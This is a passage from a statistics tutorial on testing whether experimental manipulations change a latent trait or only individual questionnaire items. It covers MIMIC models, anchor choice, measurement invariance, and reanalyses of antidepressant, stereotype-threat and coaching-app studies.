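The choice of anchor has to rest on the items' content. Item 1 would be a good anchor if it covered something countable while the others required self-judgement. Participants who spent three months among outgoing people might rate themselves against a higher standard, so their self-ratings would stay flat while their behaviour changed. But if the programme consisted of sending people to parties, an item about parties would be the worst anchor on the scale. Similarly, an item on insomnia is a poor anchor in a trial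 of a drug that disturbs sleep, and an item whose wording appears in a persona prompt is a poor anchor for measuring that prompt's effect.

Items 2 to 5 also don't show whether B affects the trait at all. With 200 people per condition, the estimate of 0.17 has a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with no change in the trait. An estimate of this size would need about 400 people per condition to reach significance.

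Wallin and Huang warn that using an item as an anchor doesn't mean it has no direct effect. In their example, three of five items have no direct effect and the other two have direct effects of 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If a researcher picks the item with the 0.8 effect as the anchor, the estimated trait difference rises by 0.8, and the three items with no direct effect appear to have direct effects of −0.8. According to Halpin and Gilbert, the choice of anchors can reverse the direction of the estimated trait difference.

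### Searching for the paths to free

When no item is an obvious anchor, researchers often use the data to choose anchors. They start with every δ_j fixed at zero, work out how much freeing each one would improve the fit, free the one that would improve it most, and repeat until the remaining misfit is no longer significant.

The search works for manipulation B. Freeing the path to item 1 reduces the misfit from 139 to 0.2, while freeing any other path leaves it between 95 and 134.

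The search goes wrong with another invented manipulation, C, which does not affect the trait but adds 0.50 to the answers on items 1 and 2, perhaps because a training video repeated their wording. With 200 people per condition and no sampling error, the misfit starts at 34.0. Freeing item 3, which C does not affect, lowers it to 19.4, while freeing item 1 or item 2 lowers it only to about 26. The search therefore frees item 3, then items 4 and 5, and stops with a misfit of 0.5. In the final model, the trait rises by 0.66 and items 3, 4 and 5 have direct effects of −0.39, −0.33 and −0.26, although all four true effects are zero.

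This happens because items 1 and 2 have the highest loadings. With no direct effects allowed, the best-fitting model attributes much of their shift to the trait, so the three items that did not move appear to have direct effects in the opposite direction. Allowing direct effects on only items 1 and 2 would have fitted perfectly with one path fewer, but a search that adds one path at a time never reaches that model.

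Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of a related routine, *item purification*, in which the researcher revises a set of anchors step by step. The result can depend on the initial anchors and on whether the routine adds or removes items. When several items have direct effects, some can hide others, and items without direct effects can appear to have them. Halpin and Gilbert report earlier findings that item-by-item tests can fail badly once more than 20% of the items, such as two items on a five-item scale, have direct effects in the same direction.

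Searching for direct effects also leads to overfitting. With 20 items and a 5% test for each, one direct effect is expected to be significant by chance even if the manipulation acts only through the trait. Because the researcher uses the same answers to choose the path and to test it, the p-value is too small and the estimated effect is too large on average. Searching in half of the participants and testing the result in the other half removes this bias. It would not help with manipulation C, where the error is not due to chance and would appear in both halves.

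### Assuming that most direct effects are zero

Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs neither known anchors nor a search for them. It assumes that most items have no direct effect, or only a small one. The researcher first estimates the model with an arbitrary item as a temporary anchor. This gives one of infinitely many equivalent solutions, and varying c gives the others. The researcher then chooses the solution with the smallest sum of absolute direct effects.

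With the linear equations, this sum has a simple form. Since δ_j = shift_j − loading_j × β, the quantity to minimise is

sum over items of loading_j × | shift_j / loading_j − β |

The value of β that minimises it is the median of the ratios of shift to loading, weighted by loading. For manipulation B, the ratios in ascending order are 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.25 and 1.38, with weights of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Half of the total weight is 1.5, and the cumulative weight first reaches this at the ratio of 0.20. The estimated trait change is therefore 0.20, with a direct effect of 0.94 on item 1 and none larger than 0.04 on the others. This nearly matches the result with items 2 to 5 as anchors, but we did not have to specify any anchors. Raising the ratio of item 1 to 5 or 50 would not change the median.

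For manipulation C, the method doesn't give a unique estimate of the trait change. Three of the five items have a ratio of exactly zero, but their loadings add up to 1.5, only half of the total. As a result, every trait change between 0 and 0.625 gives the same sum of direct effects. Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if all loadings are equal and more than half of the items have no direct effects. If the largest loading is twice the smallest, as here, their guarantee requires more than two thirds, or four of the five items. The requirement is weaker if some direct effects are positive and others negative.

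Unlike older methods that also look for solutions with few direct effects, such as LASSO, this method gives valid p-values and confidence intervals. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, with 25 yes-or-no items and 500 or 1,000 people, the proportion of false discoveries stayed below the intended 5% in every setting. With 500 people, modest direct effects and items of moderate easiness, the method ranked an affected item above an unaffected one about 94% of the time, compared with 86% for a test that used one correct anchor and about 80% for LASSO.

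These simulations favor the method because the data satisfied its assumption in every setting. In the hardest setting, 14 of the 25 items had direct effects, but eight were positive and six negative, so they largely balanced out. An experimenter who tries to raise a score will probably produce mostly positive direct effects.

Chen and colleagues also compared men's and women's answers to the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, using data from 1,432 people in the United Kingdom. Of the 23 extraversion items, 11 showed differential functioning. At the same level of extraversion, women were more likely to say that they had many friends, and men were more likely to say that they nearly always had a "ready answer". LASSO flagged seven items, including six of these 11. If almost half of the items on an established extraversion scale function differently for men and women, the assumption that most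 items have no direct effect is close to failing, though here too the effects went in both directions. The comparison doesn't involve a manipulation, so it cannot show how common direct effects are in experiments.

### Treating item effects as random draws

A different approach gives up trying to decide which items have direct effects and estimates how much the effects vary. It has the cumbersome name of *item-level heterogeneous treatment effect* model. For yes-or-no answers it can be written as

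log odds of "yes" = trait + easiness_j + ζ_j × condition

The trait depends on the condition through β, as in the MIMIC model, and ζ_j (zeta) is how much the effect on item j differs from the average effect. The model treats the ζ_j as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, instead of estimating each one freely. The assumption that they average zero serves as an anchor, because adding c to β would make the average of the ζ_j equal to −c.

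A larger σ means a larger departure from full mediation only if all loadings are equal, as this version of the model assumes. In the running example, the raw shifts give an average effect of 0.30 for both manipulations, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for A and 0.45 for B. A's 0.08 comes entirely from unequal loadings, since it equals the trait change of 0.5 multiplied by the loadings' standard deviation of 0.16.

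It therefore helps to divide σ by the average effect. Under full mediation this ratio equals the standard deviation of the loadings divided by their mean, which is 0.26 in the example. The ratio is also 0.26 for A, but it is 1.5 for B.

### The antidepressant trials

*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* applied this model to the 17-item Hamilton scale in a reanalysis of placebo-controlled trials, and σ was about 0.9 times the average effect. Full mediation could produce that much variation only if the standard deviation of the loadings were nearly as large as their mean. That could happen if several items hardly measured depression, but then the total score would be a poor measure of depression.

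Letting the effect vary across items also makes the estimate of the average effect less certain. The estimate was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.027 when the effect had to be the same for every item, and −0.20 with a standard error of 0.052 when it could vary. The standard error increased almost entirely because there are few items. If we treat the 17 items as a sample from all the items that could appear on a depression scale, the choice of items alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.18 / √17 = 0.045. Combining this with the 0.027 from the choice of patients gives 0.052. Recruiting more patients would not reduce the part that comes from the choice of items, which only adding items can do.

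The right standard error depends on the question. According to *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025), the model with a constant effect estimates the effect on the items that people answered, while the model with varying effects includes the uncertainty about the average over a population of items. The smaller standard error, from the constant-effect model, is enough for testing whether SSRIs lower this particular score. A claim about depression, which other items could have measured equally well, needs the larger one from the varying-effects model. The average effect is clearly different from zero even with the larger standard error.

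The reanalysis also predicts the effect on a depression item that was not on the scale:

−0.204 ± 1.96 × √(0.034 + 0.003) = −0.58 to 0.17

The 0.034 is σ², and the 0.003 is the squared standard error of the average. A new item could therefore show a benefit almost three times the average or a moderate worsening. If SSRIs acted only through one trait that all the items measure, a new item should show a benefit in proportion to its loading, and no item that measures depression should get worse. But the interval assumes that the 17 items are random draws from a normal distribution. Max Hamilton chose them deliberately, and three of them concern insomnia, which SSRIs can cause.

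When the 24 trials were analysed separately, the average σ was 0.13, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.08 and 0.19. Pooling different trials therefore does not fully explain the variation between items, although the variation is smaller within trials. Dropout is a more serious problem for the estimate. The analysis excludes over a third of the 8,262 people in the trials because they left before the sixth week, for reasons that included side effects and lack of benefit. The remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable, and they may lack the patients who had the worst insomnia from the drug.

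Despite these weaknesses, the result matters for comparing antidepressants. Amitriptyline and mirtazapine cause sleepiness and increase appetite, roughly the opposite of the side effects of SSRIs. On a scale with many items about sleep and appetite, they could look more effective than SSRIs even if both kinds of drug changed depression equally.

Such variation is also common outside psychiatry. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. Halpin and Gilbert report that in an earlier round of this work, 46 of 73 outcome measures showed statistically significant variation between items.

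Item effects can also make a treatment seem to help some people more than others. Suppose a reading programme helps children only with easy questions. Strong readers already get these right, so their scores barely move, and the programme seems to work better for weak readers. In *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of a reading programme for second-graders. They found that any apparent difference in benefit between children with high and low initial ability came from a correlation between how easy an item was and how much the programme affected it.

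### Testing whether the choice of items drives the result

Halpin and Gilbert object that the random-effects model cannot show whether a reported effect comes from a change in the trait. The model defines the ζ_j as deviations from the average, so β contains both the trait effect and the average direct effect. If a manipulation had a direct effect of 0.30 on every item and no effect on the trait, and all loadings were equal, the model would estimate β as 0.30 and σ as zero.

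Their own test compares two estimates of the trait change. Both are based on an effect for each item, which is the difference in intercepts between treatment and control divided by the item's loading. For linear answers, this is the ratio of shift to loading. The *naive* estimate is the plain average of these effects. The *robust* estimate is a weighted average that gives an item less weight the further its effect lies from the centre of the others, and no weight if the gap is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce. The procedure recalculates the centre and the weights until they stop changing.

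For manipulation A, the naive and robust estimates are both 0.50. For manipulation B, the naive estimate is 0.43, while the robust estimate, which discards item 1, is about 0.19. The test divides the difference, 0.24, by its standard error. A significant result means that the reported effect depends heavily on which items the researcher included.

Halpin and Gilbert prove that, with enough respondents, the robust estimate approaches the effect that the largest number of items share. If all the affected items deviate by the same amount, this shared effect is the true trait change as long as the affected items are in the minority. If they all deviate by different amounts, two unaffected items are enough in principle. Under manipulation C, three items have an effect of 0 and the other two have effects of 0.63 and 0.71, so the robust estimate would reach the correct answer with a large enough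 sample, whereas the weighted median was undecided. The smaller the gaps between the item effects, the more respondents the procedure needs to tell them apart.

The test checks a narrower condition than T0. If one item has a direct effect of +0.3 and another with the same loading has one of −0.3, full mediation does not hold, but the naive average is still correct and the test should not reject. The test suits a researcher who only wants to know whether to trust the overall effect.

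In simulations with 16 items and 500 people per group, Halpin and Gilbert set a true effect of 0.4 on the items, then cancelled it on some of them. With no cancelled items, the test rejected 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It rejected 33% of the time when two items had no effect, 61% with four and 75% with eight. So even when a quarter of the items don't respond, the test misses the problem about two times in five. When more than eight items have no effect, the robust estimate moves to zero, the value most items now share. The test still rejects, but the difference between the two estimates changes sign. The sign therefore shows whether the naive estimate is too high or too low only if most items are sound.

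Education researchers have a reason to want such a test. Halpin and Gilbert cite two meta-analyses in which mathematics and science programmes had effects 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations larger on the researchers' own tests than on independently developed ones. The researchers' tests may match what the programme taught more closely, or even reuse its material.

Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials, on subjects ranging from reading in the United States to financial literacy in Brazil. The two estimates differed significantly in 8 datasets, three of them from a single study, compared with about two expected by chance alone. In 11 datasets, the robust estimate discarded no items. Some of these trials therefore had direct effects large enough to distort the result, but far from all did.

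Halpin and Gilbert then tested whether direct effects explain the advantage of researcher-developed tests. In these datasets the advantage was 0.30 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.16 and was no longer significant after they adjusted for the size of the gap between the naive and robust estimates. They caution that the sample is small and that 5 of the 11 independently developed outcomes came from one study. Another problem is that the gap is the naive estimate minus the robust one, so a dataset with a large naive estimate will tend to have a large gap. The gap can therefore seem to explain the effect even if this is partly because the gap is calculated from that effect.

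A later meta-analysis, *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026), avoids this overlap by using the standard deviation of the item effects, and gets a much smaller estimate. Across 54 effect sizes from 32 studies, effects were larger when item effects varied more, but accounting for this variation reduced the advantage of researcher-developed tests only from 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations. Uneven item effects are common in trials, but they explain little of why researchers get better results on their own tests.

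## Comparing the measurement model between manipulated and control conditions

A manipulation can change an item's loading, but the basic MIMIC model does not allow for this. Researchers can instead fit the one-factor model separately in each condition and check which parameters agree. Psychometricians developed this method, *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*, to compare groups such as men and women, but researchers can also use it to compare experimental conditions.

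The comparison tests *measurement invariance*, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993: once we know a person's trait level, their group gives no further information about their answers. This is the condition that defines full mediation, applied to groups of any kind. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Meredith's definition to people and language models that answer the same personality questionnaire. They argue that if invariance fails there, either the questionnaire is flawed or personality works differently in the two. In an experiment, however, random assignment produces groups that initially differ only by chance, so a failure larger than chance would produce is an effect of the manipulation.

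### The four levels of invariance

With separate parameters for each condition c, the one-factor equation becomes

X_j = intercept_jc + loading_jc × trait + error_jc

Invariance requires the intercepts, loadings and error variances to be the same in every condition. The mean and variance of the trait may differ, because the manipulation is allowed to change the trait. Researchers usually add these requirements one at a time.

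| Model | What must be equal across conditions | What a failure means in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Only the pattern of which items measure which trait | Some items now vary together for a reason other than the trait |
| Metric | Also the loadings | An item responds to the trait differently under the manipulation |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The manipulation has a direct effect on an item |
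| Strict | Also the error variances | Answers to an item scatter more, or less, around the level that the trait predicts |

Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen, in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance* (2005), explain how one disturbance can produce each kind of failure. Suppose a manipulation causes unmeasured anxiety, which lowers answers to item 4. If everybody becomes equally anxious, the intercept of item 4 falls and nothing else changes. If some people become more anxious than others, the error variance of item 4 also rises. If anxiety of varying strength also affects item 3, the two items covary more than their loadings predict, and the one-factor pattern no longer holds. If anxiety lowers answers to item 4 more for people with a higher trait level, the loading of item 4 falls.

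When an item's loading differs between conditions, the gap between the two conditions' expected answers depends on the trait level. The difference between the intercepts equals this gap only at trait level zero, so there is little point in requiring the intercepts to be equal.

Loadings also need a common unit. Halving every loading in the manipulated condition would have the same effect on the covariances as halving the trait's standard deviation, so no data could separate the two explanations. The metric model therefore tests only whether the loadings have the same ratios to one another in both conditions, which gives 4 degrees of freedom with five items and two conditions. If only item 1's loading halves in the manipulated condition, but the researcher fixes it at 1 in both conditions to set the unit, the other four loadings will appear to have doubled.

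In the configural and metric models, each condition has its own intercepts, so these models can fit any shift. The scalar model gives both conditions the same five intercepts, so a single change in the average trait level has to account for all five shifts. The scalar step therefore tests the same proportionality as T0, again with 4 degrees of freedom. Manipulation B, which raised item 1 by 1.10 and the other items by 0.10, passes the configural and metric steps perfectly and fails at the scalar step.

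### Judging the loss of fit

Each added requirement can only make the fit worse, so the researcher has to decide whether it worsens by more than chance would explain. The *chi-square difference test* subtracts the less restricted model's chi-square from the more restricted model's. If the added equalities hold, the difference follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each independent equality.

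Like T0, this difference grows with the number of respondents, so a very large sample leads to rejection over trivial discrepancies. Many researchers therefore also look at the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Under one common rule, they reject the added equalities if the CFI falls by more than 0.010, and a stricter rule lowers this limit to 0.002. Similar rules for the RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, set the limit at a rise of 0.010 or 0.015.

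Olaru and colleagues tested such rules by simulation before applying them to the coaching study. Their simulated data had three indicators, three measurement occasions, a comparison group of 300 and a target group of 25 to 200. For intercepts, the limit of 0.002 detected 73% of violations and falsely flagged 3% of invariant cases. For loadings, the same limit detected 68% of violations but falsely flagged 17% of invariant cases, so they relaxed it to 0.003, which lowered detection to 64% and false alarms to 11%. A limit that works well for intercepts can thus work poorly for loadings, and a study with a different design would need its own simulation.

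When a step fails, researchers look for the parameters responsible, usually with the *modification index*, an estimate of how far chi-square would fall if one parameter could differ between conditions. They free the parameter with the largest index, refit, and continue with the next step. The result is *partial invariance*, in which most parameters are equal and a few are not. Researchers can still estimate the change in the trait, using the items with equal parameters as anchor items. The search can go wrong in the same way as the search for direct effects in a MIMIC model. Early choices also affect later ones, because every later index depends on which parameters are already free.

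Fu and Green propose the same nested comparison as a check on excludability, the assumption that a treatment does not affect the measurement errors. They compare a violation to measuring outcomes in miles for the control group and kilometres for the treatment group, which would make a difference in averages misleading. Their flexible model allows the treatment to shift the average trait level and also allows the conditions to have different loadings and error variances. The researcher then tests whether requiring the loadings and error variances to be equal makes the fit significantly worse.

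In the canvassing trial example, a researcher can use people's earlier attitudes to calculate the ratio of the two indices' loadings within each condition and check whether the conversation changed it.

### Why equal loadings are not enough

Many published studies stop the series of tests too early. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, report that Wicherts counted 110 studies in psychology journals in 2005 that used this method to examine invariance. Only 27 tested the intercepts. In the abstracts of 69 studies, researchers claimed that invariance held, mostly because the loadings appeared equal, but only 16 of these studies could rule out differences in intercepts.

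Testing only the loadings provides almost no information about direct effects, because adding a constant to everyone's answer on an item does not change the loadings.

Wicherts and Dolan's reanalysis of a Dutch intelligence test for children shows how much a test of loadings alone can miss. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had found equal loadings for Dutch and immigrant children, and concluded that the intelligence test was only slightly biased. Wicherts and Dolan compared 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority with 131 seven-year-olds whose families came from Turkey or Morocco. The loadings were again equal, but the intercepts were not. A vocabulary subtest had the lowest loading of the three subtests of its factor, but the groups differed on it by 2.26 standard deviations. A difference in the shared ability could have produced this gap only if the subtest's loading had been about twice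 that of the other two.

They found two more subtests with lower intercepts for the immigrant children. In one, children learned names from Dutch fairy tales, and the other was storytelling. Together, the three differences lowered the immigrant children's estimated IQ by about 7 points, if the other nine subtests were unbiased. The Dutch education ministry used IQ cut-offs such as 70 and 85 to select children for special education, so an error of that size could change where a child went to school.

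### When the averages do not move

A manipulation can also change a loading without changing any averages. Suppose manipulation D does not affect the trait but makes answers to item 1 unrelated to it, with the same average as before. The loading of item 1 then falls from 0.8 to 0. People one unit above the trait average now answer item 1 on average 0.8 lower than they would have in the control condition, and people one unit below answer 0.8 higher.

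T0 is zero because no item has shifted. The MIMIC model also misses the difference in item 1's loading, because it pools the two conditions. With equal numbers in each condition, the pooled covariance between items 1 and 2 is the average of 0.56 and 0, which is 0.28. The covariances of item 1 with the other items are halved in the same way. A model with a loading of 0.4 for item 1, no trait effect and no direct effects fits these pooled covariances perfectly. Fitting a separate model to each condition would give item 1 a loading of 0.8 in one and 0 in the other.

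### Stereotype threat as measurement bias

Wicherts and colleagues found something close to this pattern in an experiment on *stereotype threat*. The theory, associated with the psychologist Claude Steele, is that people do worse on a test when the situation reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group's ability. Wicherts and colleagues argue that such a reminder can lower people's scores but not their ability, at least in the short term. Two equally able people would then have different expected scores, and invariance would fail. They tested for such failures in three experiments, using whole subtests instead of items. Because they assumed that threat does not change ability, they also tested whether the average and spread of ability within each ethnic group or sex were the same in all conditions.

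#### Dutch secondary schools

The school experiment included 295 pupils aged 13 to 16, 157 from the Dutch majority and 138 from families with roots in Morocco, Turkey, Suriname or the Antilles. They took short tests of numerical ability, abstract reasoning and verbal reasoning. The researchers handed out two versions of the test booklet at random. In the threat version, each test was labelled an intelligence test, and 14 questions about ethnic and cultural background came before the tests. The control version did not mention intelligence and had the background questions after the tests.

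The threat version did not significantly lower the minority pupils' average on any test. On numerical ability, the hardest test and the one on which Wicherts and colleagues expected the largest effect, their average was 4.67 under threat and 4.88 in the control condition. But constraining the loadings to be equal across the four groups (two ethnic groups in two conditions) raised chi-square by 14.73 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.023), and nearly all the misfit came from the numerical test among minority pupils under threat. In that group, the test's loading was not significantly different from zero and its error variance was 6.33, compared with 0.92 and 3.47 in the other three groups. The common ability factor explained about 0.1% of the variance in these pupils' numerical scores and 30% in the other groups' scores.

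Wicherts and colleagues suggest that the threat hurt the more able minority pupils, who may care more about doing well at school, and slightly helped the weaker ones, so the average hardly changed. This explanation is attractive but rests on 73 pupils and three tests. Wicherts and colleagues acknowledge that with so few tests, a change in the numerical test is hard to distinguish from a change in the other two. Other results also fit the theory poorly. The only significant drop in an average score was in abstract reasoning among majority pupils, who averaged 9.24 under threat and 10.42 without it. The intercept of that test also differed between majority and minority pupils in the control condition, so the two groups' scores on it were not comparable even without the manipulation.

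#### Easy and difficult mathematics

Wicherts and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by O'Brien and Crandall, who told some students that a mathematics test had been shown to produce gender differences and told others that it had not. The students took an easy test, a difficult test and a test of persistence at mental arithmetic. Among women, being told of gender differences raised the average on the easy test from 6.37 to 8.18 and lowered the average on the difficult test from 7.99 to 6.81. A change in one trait cannot explain this if both tests load positively on it, because it would move both averages in the same direction.

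The factor analysis adds less here than it seems to. Wicherts and colleagues had to leave out the 30 women in the control condition, because two of the tests correlated negatively in that group. They compared the 28 women under threat with 101 men from both conditions. The model fitted well with equal loadings and error variances, but requiring equal intercepts as well raised chi-square by 16.38 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.003) and lowered the CFI from 1.000 to 0.896. At the same level of ability, the women scored lower than the men on the difficult test and higher on the easy one.

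Without the women's control group, this comparison cannot separate an effect of the threat from an existing difference between the sexes. The evidence that the threat caused the pattern is the randomised comparison of the women's averages. Because Wicherts and colleagues freed the intercepts of two of the three tests, the estimated gap in ability between men and women depends entirely on the persistence test, the only one whose intercept is still held equal across groups.

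#### Arithmetic in Amsterdam

The strongest of the three experiments gave four arithmetic subtests to 283 psychology students, about half of them women. A computer randomly assigned each student to one of three introductions. The control text did not mention sex differences, the "nullified" text said that men and women did equally well on the test, and the threat text said that women scored lower on all four subtests.

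| Subtest | Women, control | Women, nullified | Women, threat | Men, control | Men, nullified | Men, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10.23 | 11.70 | 9.96 | 13.28 | 14.18 | 12.20 |
| Number series | 7.60 | 7.11 | 5.62 | 8.52 | 8.56 | 9.22 |
| Worded problems | 6.40 | 6.72 | 5.74 | 8.39 | 7.60 | 7.44 |
| Sums | 11.55 | 11.21 | 11.81 | 12.90 | 13.14 | 12.97 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal across the six groups hardly changed the fit (chi-square rose by 8.78 on 15 degrees of freedom). The error variances were not all equal, so Wicherts and colleagues freed three of them. Constraining the intercepts to be equal then raised chi-square by 41.34 on 15 degrees of freedom, above the 5% threshold of 25.0. The two largest modification indices were for the number series intercepts of women and men under threat. With these two freed, the intercept was estimated at 5.92 for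 women under threat, 8.40 for men under threat and 7.19 in the other four groups.

Requiring men's average ability to be the same in all three conditions, and likewise women's, did not significantly worsen the fit (3.93 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.42). The threat therefore changed scores on one subtest but had no detectable effect on the arithmetic ability that the four subtests share, as in the items-only diagram. Wicherts and colleagues had expected the threat to affect number series, the hardest subtest, so this result did not come only from a search through modification indices. With 45 to 50 people per group, though, the test could have missed a small effect on the shared ability.

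The rise among men is less certain, because their average number-series score was not significantly higher under threat. The model estimates a direct effect for them partly because they did somewhat worse on arithmetic and worded problems, which makes their number-series score high relative to their estimated ability.

Wicherts and colleagues then compared men and women within each condition, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. In the control condition strict invariance held, so the difference between men's and women's scores could reflect a difference in ability. With the threat text, constraining the intercepts to be equal raised chi-square by 22.42 on 3 degrees of freedom. With the nullified text the intercepts were equal, but men's scores on two subtests varied more than women's. So a text of two or three sentences changed whether the test was comparable between the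 sexes.

Wicherts and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues exposed half of 86 Black and 86 White participants to stereotype threat in a simulated job selection and found no effect on average scores. Invariance mostly held in these data too. Wicherts and colleagues conclude that threat probably did not cause the difference between the groups' scores, but they add that a sample of this size may be too small to reveal a violation of invariance.

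### Which part of a trait did the coaching app change?

Olaru and colleagues used the same tests for a different purpose, to find out whether a coaching app had changed a whole trait domain, only some of its facets, or only single questionnaire items. The app, PEACH, is a chatbot that sent users daily exercises and feedback. Users filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire before the coaching, after it, and again three months later. Of the 1,523 people who completed the first questionnaire, 552 completed the second. Olaru and colleagues studied the group that wanted to become more extraverted and the two larger groups, who wanted to become less emotionally negative (168 people) or more conscientious (140).

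The conditions to compare here are mainly the three measurement occasions. A scale has scalar invariance over time if one change in the trait explains how all its indicators moved. Olaru and colleagues tested this at two levels. The model for a trait domain used the averages of its three facets as indicators, so a failure meant that the facets had not changed in proportion to their loadings. The model for each facet used its four items, so a failure meant that the items had not changed in proportion to their loadings. They required equal intercepts over time first in the goal group and then in the comparison group, so they could see which group a failure came from.

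The table shows the CFI of the domain models for people's descriptions of themselves.

| Trait domain | Equal loadings | Also equal intercepts over time in the goal group | Also equal intercepts over time in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotionality | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.968 |
| Extraversion | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.976 |

The loadings were stable, so people's answers were related to one another in much the same way before and after the coaching, but the intercepts changed. Holding the intercepts equal in the goal group lowered the CFI by 0.018 for extraversion and 0.013 for conscientiousness, far more than the limit of 0.002, but by only 0.003 for negative emotionality. Extraversion failed this test because sociability rose much more than the other two facets. In the conscientiousness group, productiveness rose by 0.64 standard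 deviations and organisation by 0.42, while responsibility did not change significantly. All three facets of negative emotionality fell, anxiety by 0.57, emotional volatility by 0.36 and depression by 0.22.

Four of the nine facets also failed when Olaru and colleagues modelled their items. The depression score fell because people agreed more with the facet's two reverse-keyed items, "Stays optimistic after experiencing a setback" and "Feels secure, comfortable with self". Their answers to the two items about feeling sad and depressed did not change significantly. Olaru and colleagues conclude that the coaching improved people's coping and self-acceptance rather than making them sad less often. But the coaching may also have made people more willing to agree with favourable statements about themselves, since both items that changed are reverse-keyed. In the responsibility facet, only agreement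 with being steady and dependable rose.

These results support a narrower claim than "the app made people more extraverted", but the results cannot show that the app caused even the narrower change, because people chose their own goals. Those who wanted more extraversion began 1.11 standard deviations below the comparison group on sociability but only 0.40 below it on assertiveness and energy level. People who join a study when their score is unusually low tend to score closer to the average the next time, and this would raise sociability more than the other two facets. It explains the conscientiousness results less well, because responsibility began almost as far below the comparison group as productiveness did but hardly changed. The original trial had a randomised waiting-list group, which showed no change towards people's goals, but the waiting period lasted only four weeks.

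The CFI fell by another 0.019 when the comparison group's conscientiousness intercepts also had to stay the same over time, a larger drop than for the people who were working on conscientiousness. Seven of the nine facets failed in the comparison groups too. Olaru and colleagues suggest that the exercises had side effects on traits that people were not trying to change. Answering the same questionnaire repeatedly could also have changed how people read some of the items. The comparison groups were also much larger (412 people for conscientiousness), so the same amount of uneven change affects the fit more in them.

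Friends, relatives and partners rated 342 of the participants on a shorter form of the questionnaire. For people who wanted to become more extraverted, constraining the intercepts to be equal over time lowered the CFI by 0.007, again exceeding the 0.002 limit. The observers reported a rise in assertiveness of 0.40 standard deviations by the last measurement and no significant rise in sociability, whereas the participants had reported the reverse. Most of the observers knew the participants very well, and Olaru and colleagues note that someone trying to be more sociable may practise mainly with new acquaintances, whom the study did not survey.

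## What a passed or failed test leaves undecided

If all three facets of extraversion had risen in proportion to their loadings during the coaching, the data would have passed the scalar test. That still wouldn't show that the app made people more extraverted, because any other influence that moves the facets in the same proportions would have produced the same result.

### A different cause with the same proportions

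Suppose the answers depend on a second variable besides the trait, such as the wish to seem sociable, and a manipulation changes only that variable. If weight_j is how much the answer to item j changes when the second variable rises by one unit, then

shift_j = weight_j × change in the second variable

If the items' weights on the wish to seem sociable are proportional to their loadings on the trait, a change in that wish shifts the answers in proportion to the loadings too, and no sample is large enough to reveal that the trait didn't change. Factor analysis of the control group doesn't help either. Even if people already differ in their wish to seem sociable, two variables with proportional weights produce the same pattern of covariances as one, so the model merges them into a single factor.

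If the loadings differ widely, an influence that bypasses the trait would shift items in exact proportion to their loadings only by coincidence. If the loadings are equal, any influence that moves all items by the same amount will produce proportional shifts. Suppose five items each have a loading of 0.6. A rise of 0.5 in the trait moves each item by 0.30, but a tendency to mark slightly higher numbers whatever the item says can do the same. In both cases, the ratio of shift to loading is 0.50 for every item and T0 is zero. Researchers often drop items with low loadings when they develop a scale, so the remaining loadings may be close together. Reverse-keyed items help distinguish the two explanations, because a tendency to agree raises the answers to them, whereas a rise in the trait lowers them.

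The tests can also fail to detect a change in loadings. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, show that tests of equal loadings check only the ratios between loadings. If a manipulation makes people answer more emphatically and so doubles every loading, the model will estimate a rise of 0.25 in the trait as a rise of 0.50.

### Too few respondents to reject

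A small experiment can pass the test even when the shifts are clearly out of proportion to the loadings. Suppose a manipulation doesn't change the trait but adds 0.30 to every answer on the running example's scale, whose loadings run from 0.8 to 0.4. The ratios of shift to loading range from 0.38 to 0.75. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, T0 would reject full mediation in only about 29% of experiments with 200 people per condition. Detecting the problem 80% of the time would take roughly 650 people per condition.

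An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest direct effect that would be too small to matter. The conclusion that an item has no important direct effect is then allowed only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

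For item 3, with a loading of 0.6 and the other four items as anchors, the direct effect has a standard error of about 0.087 with 200 people per condition. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14, which is wider than a margin of ±0.10. The researcher could therefore neither detect a direct effect of 0.10 nor rule one out. An 80% chance of ruling one out when the true effect is zero would require about 1,300 people per condition. The researcher also needs to justify the margin. Manipulation A moves item 3 by 0.30, so a direct effect of 0.10 would be a third of that shift.

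An equivalence test still has the earlier problem. When every item has a direct effect of 0.30, the anchors shift too, and the model attributes their shift to the trait. The expected estimate of item 3's direct effect is therefore 0.04. With enough respondents, the item would pass with a margin of 0.10, although its true direct effect is three times that margin.

### A scale about a meaningless word

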